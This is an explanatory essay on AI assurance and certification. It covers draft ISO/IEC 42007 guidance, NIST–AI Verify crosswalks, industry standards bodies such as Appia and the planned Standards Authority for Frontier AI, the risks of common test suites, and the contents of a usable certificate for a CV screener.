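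The early draft suggests that rules of this kind would make results only partly comparable. It listed 25 properties that a scheme could cover, from accuracy to verifiability. Some readers objected that assessing them all would take too long, and the drafters replied that designers could choose which ones to cover. One scheme could therefore certify a chatbot for accuracy and another could certify it for privacy, with both fully following the guidance.

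The draft would have had designers specify their requirements, test methods and sampling, so a reader could at least see how two schemes differ. Designers would also have specified who may assess, but an assessment body could demonstrate its competence through accreditation, review by its peers or its own declaration, which are hardly equivalent.

### Crosswalks between frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches clauses in one framework with clauses on the same subject in another. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA published a crosswalk between the NIST framework and AI Verify. NIST also lists a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001.

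Fairness illustrates the uses and limits of such a table. Measure 2.11 of NIST's framework recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. AI Verify also covers fairness, and its toolkit can calculate how a model's error rates differ between groups, so it is reasonable to match the two.

Suppose three vendors of CV screeners each report that they have covered fairness. Four managers at the first vendor discussed it for an hour and kept minutes. The second vendor ran the toolkit on 2,000 CVs, found a large gap between men and women, and decided to accept it. The third ran the same test and fixed the gap. All three can tick the same row, because neither framework sets a maximum gap.

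A crosswalk addresses only differences in requirements, and only at the level of topics. Assessments can still differ in the evidence, the pass mark, the version and the assessor. The two frameworks may also assess different things, since ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while a run of AI Verify's toolkit tests a model.

Chaining crosswalks makes this worse. One table might match "fair outcomes" with "management of bias", and a second might match "management of bias" with "quality of training data". Each match is defensible, but joining them replaces a check on who gets interviews with a check on data labelling.

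Crosswalks are useful for planning. A company that already follows NIST's framework can use one to find AI Verify topics it hasn't considered and to avoid writing the same policy twice. But mapping its NIST work to AI Verify doesn't show that the company meets AI Verify, and its sales staff may wrongly claim that it does.

### Shared criteria from industry

Some companies want to go further and agree on the criteria themselves. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Appia Foundation. Its initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard, along with the testing company Nemko and the insurer Armilla AI.

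Appia plans two layers of free specifications, one for what an AI system has to do and one for how assessors check it. If the second layer is precise enough, it could address the evidence and the pass mark, which a common description and a crosswalk do not address. In the June launch material, however, the Appia Foundation described the specifications as still in draft, and it had not decided whether to run its own certification schemes. It says that meeting its criteria would be "a technical result, not a legal status".

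Appia's most ambitious idea is evidence pass-through. If the provider of a language model has shown that the model meets certain criteria, a bank that builds a chatbot on it can rely on that evidence and assess only its own part. This could avoid a great deal of duplicated testing. But if the provider tested the model for data leaks without connecting it to any customer accounts, and the bank then gives its chatbot access to accounts, the provider's result is still true but is very little evidence about whether the chatbot will leak account data. Appia keeps each party accountable for its own use, so the bank would be responsible for noticing this gap.

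The other industry plan is less settled. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

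李's Chinese-language account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the Authority's planned functions: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, defining how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and approving auditors. Its founders hadn't agreed on whether it should run tests itself or which companies would belong. They didn't expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations.

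In theory, this would address the differences that the other remedies miss. Common incident rules would help people compare companies' records, and approved auditors should vary less in skill. It could also be timely, because the six companies in the White House Accord have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, as Reuters reported. Without a common source, they may write six different sets.

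The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA answers to a government agency, and the law requires most brokers to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. A developer that disliked its standards could perhaps leave.

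### How a common standard could narrow scrutiny

The companies behind both plans would help write the criteria for their own products. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight can't write them. Even a developer acting in good faith knows which tests its models handle well, and those tests will naturally seem reasonable to it.

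Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, which would give them a different role from drafting. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a separate American effort that is open to all of these groups from the start. This openness may well make it slower.

Established companies might also write rules that only they can afford to follow. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the Standards Authority would become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models.

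Even a well-meant common standard has a cost, because assessors who all run the same tests miss the same faults. Suppose a chatbot has a serious fault that any one assessor has a 60% chance of finding. If three assessors design their own tests and their chances are independent, the probability that all three miss it is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or about 6%. If they all run an identical set of tests in an identical way, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 40%. Their verdicts would agree perfectly, which a buyer could easily mistake for confirmation.

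Some parts of assurance are also ready to standardise before others. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out that it is largely unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should be in charge. A standard way to record a version number is unlikely to go out of date, but it would be premature to standardise a test for hidden objectives. Researchers don't yet know how to make a reliable one, and companies might stop looking for anything better once they had passed it.

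On the other hand, without a shared set of tests, a vendor can choose whichever scheme makes its product look best. Shared tests prevent this and raise the standard of the weakest assessors. The best compromise is probably to require a common core, reserve part of every assessment for tests the assessor chooses, and report the two sets of results separately. Buyers could compare products on the core, and assessors could use their own tests to look for problems that the core's designers missed. The second part is worth including because vendors can't predict it, though they will complain about this and the assessment will cost more.

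### What a usable certificate should state

The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 suggested that a certificate include the scheme, the requirements with their publication dates, the exact system, its intended users and uses, any uses it isn't meant for, the assessor's accreditation, and the dates of issue and expiry. This list covered the object, the requirement, the date and the assessor quite well, but it had no entry for the evidence, the result or the depth of the assessment.

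OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* partly addresses the lack of comparability by listing what assessments of advanced models should disclose. The list covers which system the assessors tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results.

Suppose the vendor of the CV screener releases version 5, and an auditor tests it on 2,000 new CVs. A certificate that a buyer could use might contain the following:

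| Item | Entry for the CV screener |
|---|---|
| Object | Version 5 of the software, with default settings and without any review by a recruiter |
| Intended use | Recommending applicants for office jobs; not for promotions or dismissals |
| Requirement and pass mark | Women's selection rate at least 80% of men's |
| Evidence and result | 300 of 1,000 men and 285 of 1,000 women invited; ratio 0.95, with a 95% margin of error from 0.83 to 1.09 |
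| Access | The auditor chose the CVs and ran the software; the vendor withheld the training data |
| Not assessed | Race, age, disability, accuracy and security |
| Assessor | Name, accreditation, who paid, and any other work for the vendor |
| Dates | Tested in November 2026; expires in November 2027 |
| Lapses early if | The vendor retrains the model or changes the cut-off for an invitation, or the ratio in use falls below 0.8 over 2,000 applicants |

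An assurance level like those for frontier AI audits could go in the row on access, but it shouldn't replace the details.

The 2024 drafting notes for ISO/IEC 42007 include the comment "Not sure how to tackle this" under the heading of patches and updates. They raise the questions of how much a company may change a certified system before it needs a new assessment, and whether a certificate could stay valid unless the system got worse. Under the second approach, someone would still have to retest the system to find out whether it had got worse.

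A workable approach would be to sort likely changes in advance by their effect on the certificate. New weights, a new cut-off or a new kind of input would end it. The vendor could update the software that runs the model and keep the certificate if a fixed set of tests, run again, gave the same results. Cosmetic changes, such as a new button colour, wouldn't affect it. The certificate could also include a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that a buyer can check that the auditor tested the same model that is installed.

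That check doesn't work for a chatbot built on a model that runs on another company's servers, because the chatbot vendor never has the file. The vendor would need a contract requiring the supplier to announce every change, and the vendor's certificate would have to lapse whenever the supplier's evidence expired. Vendors have little reason to publicise a lapse, so buyers also need a public register that shows whether a certificate is still valid.
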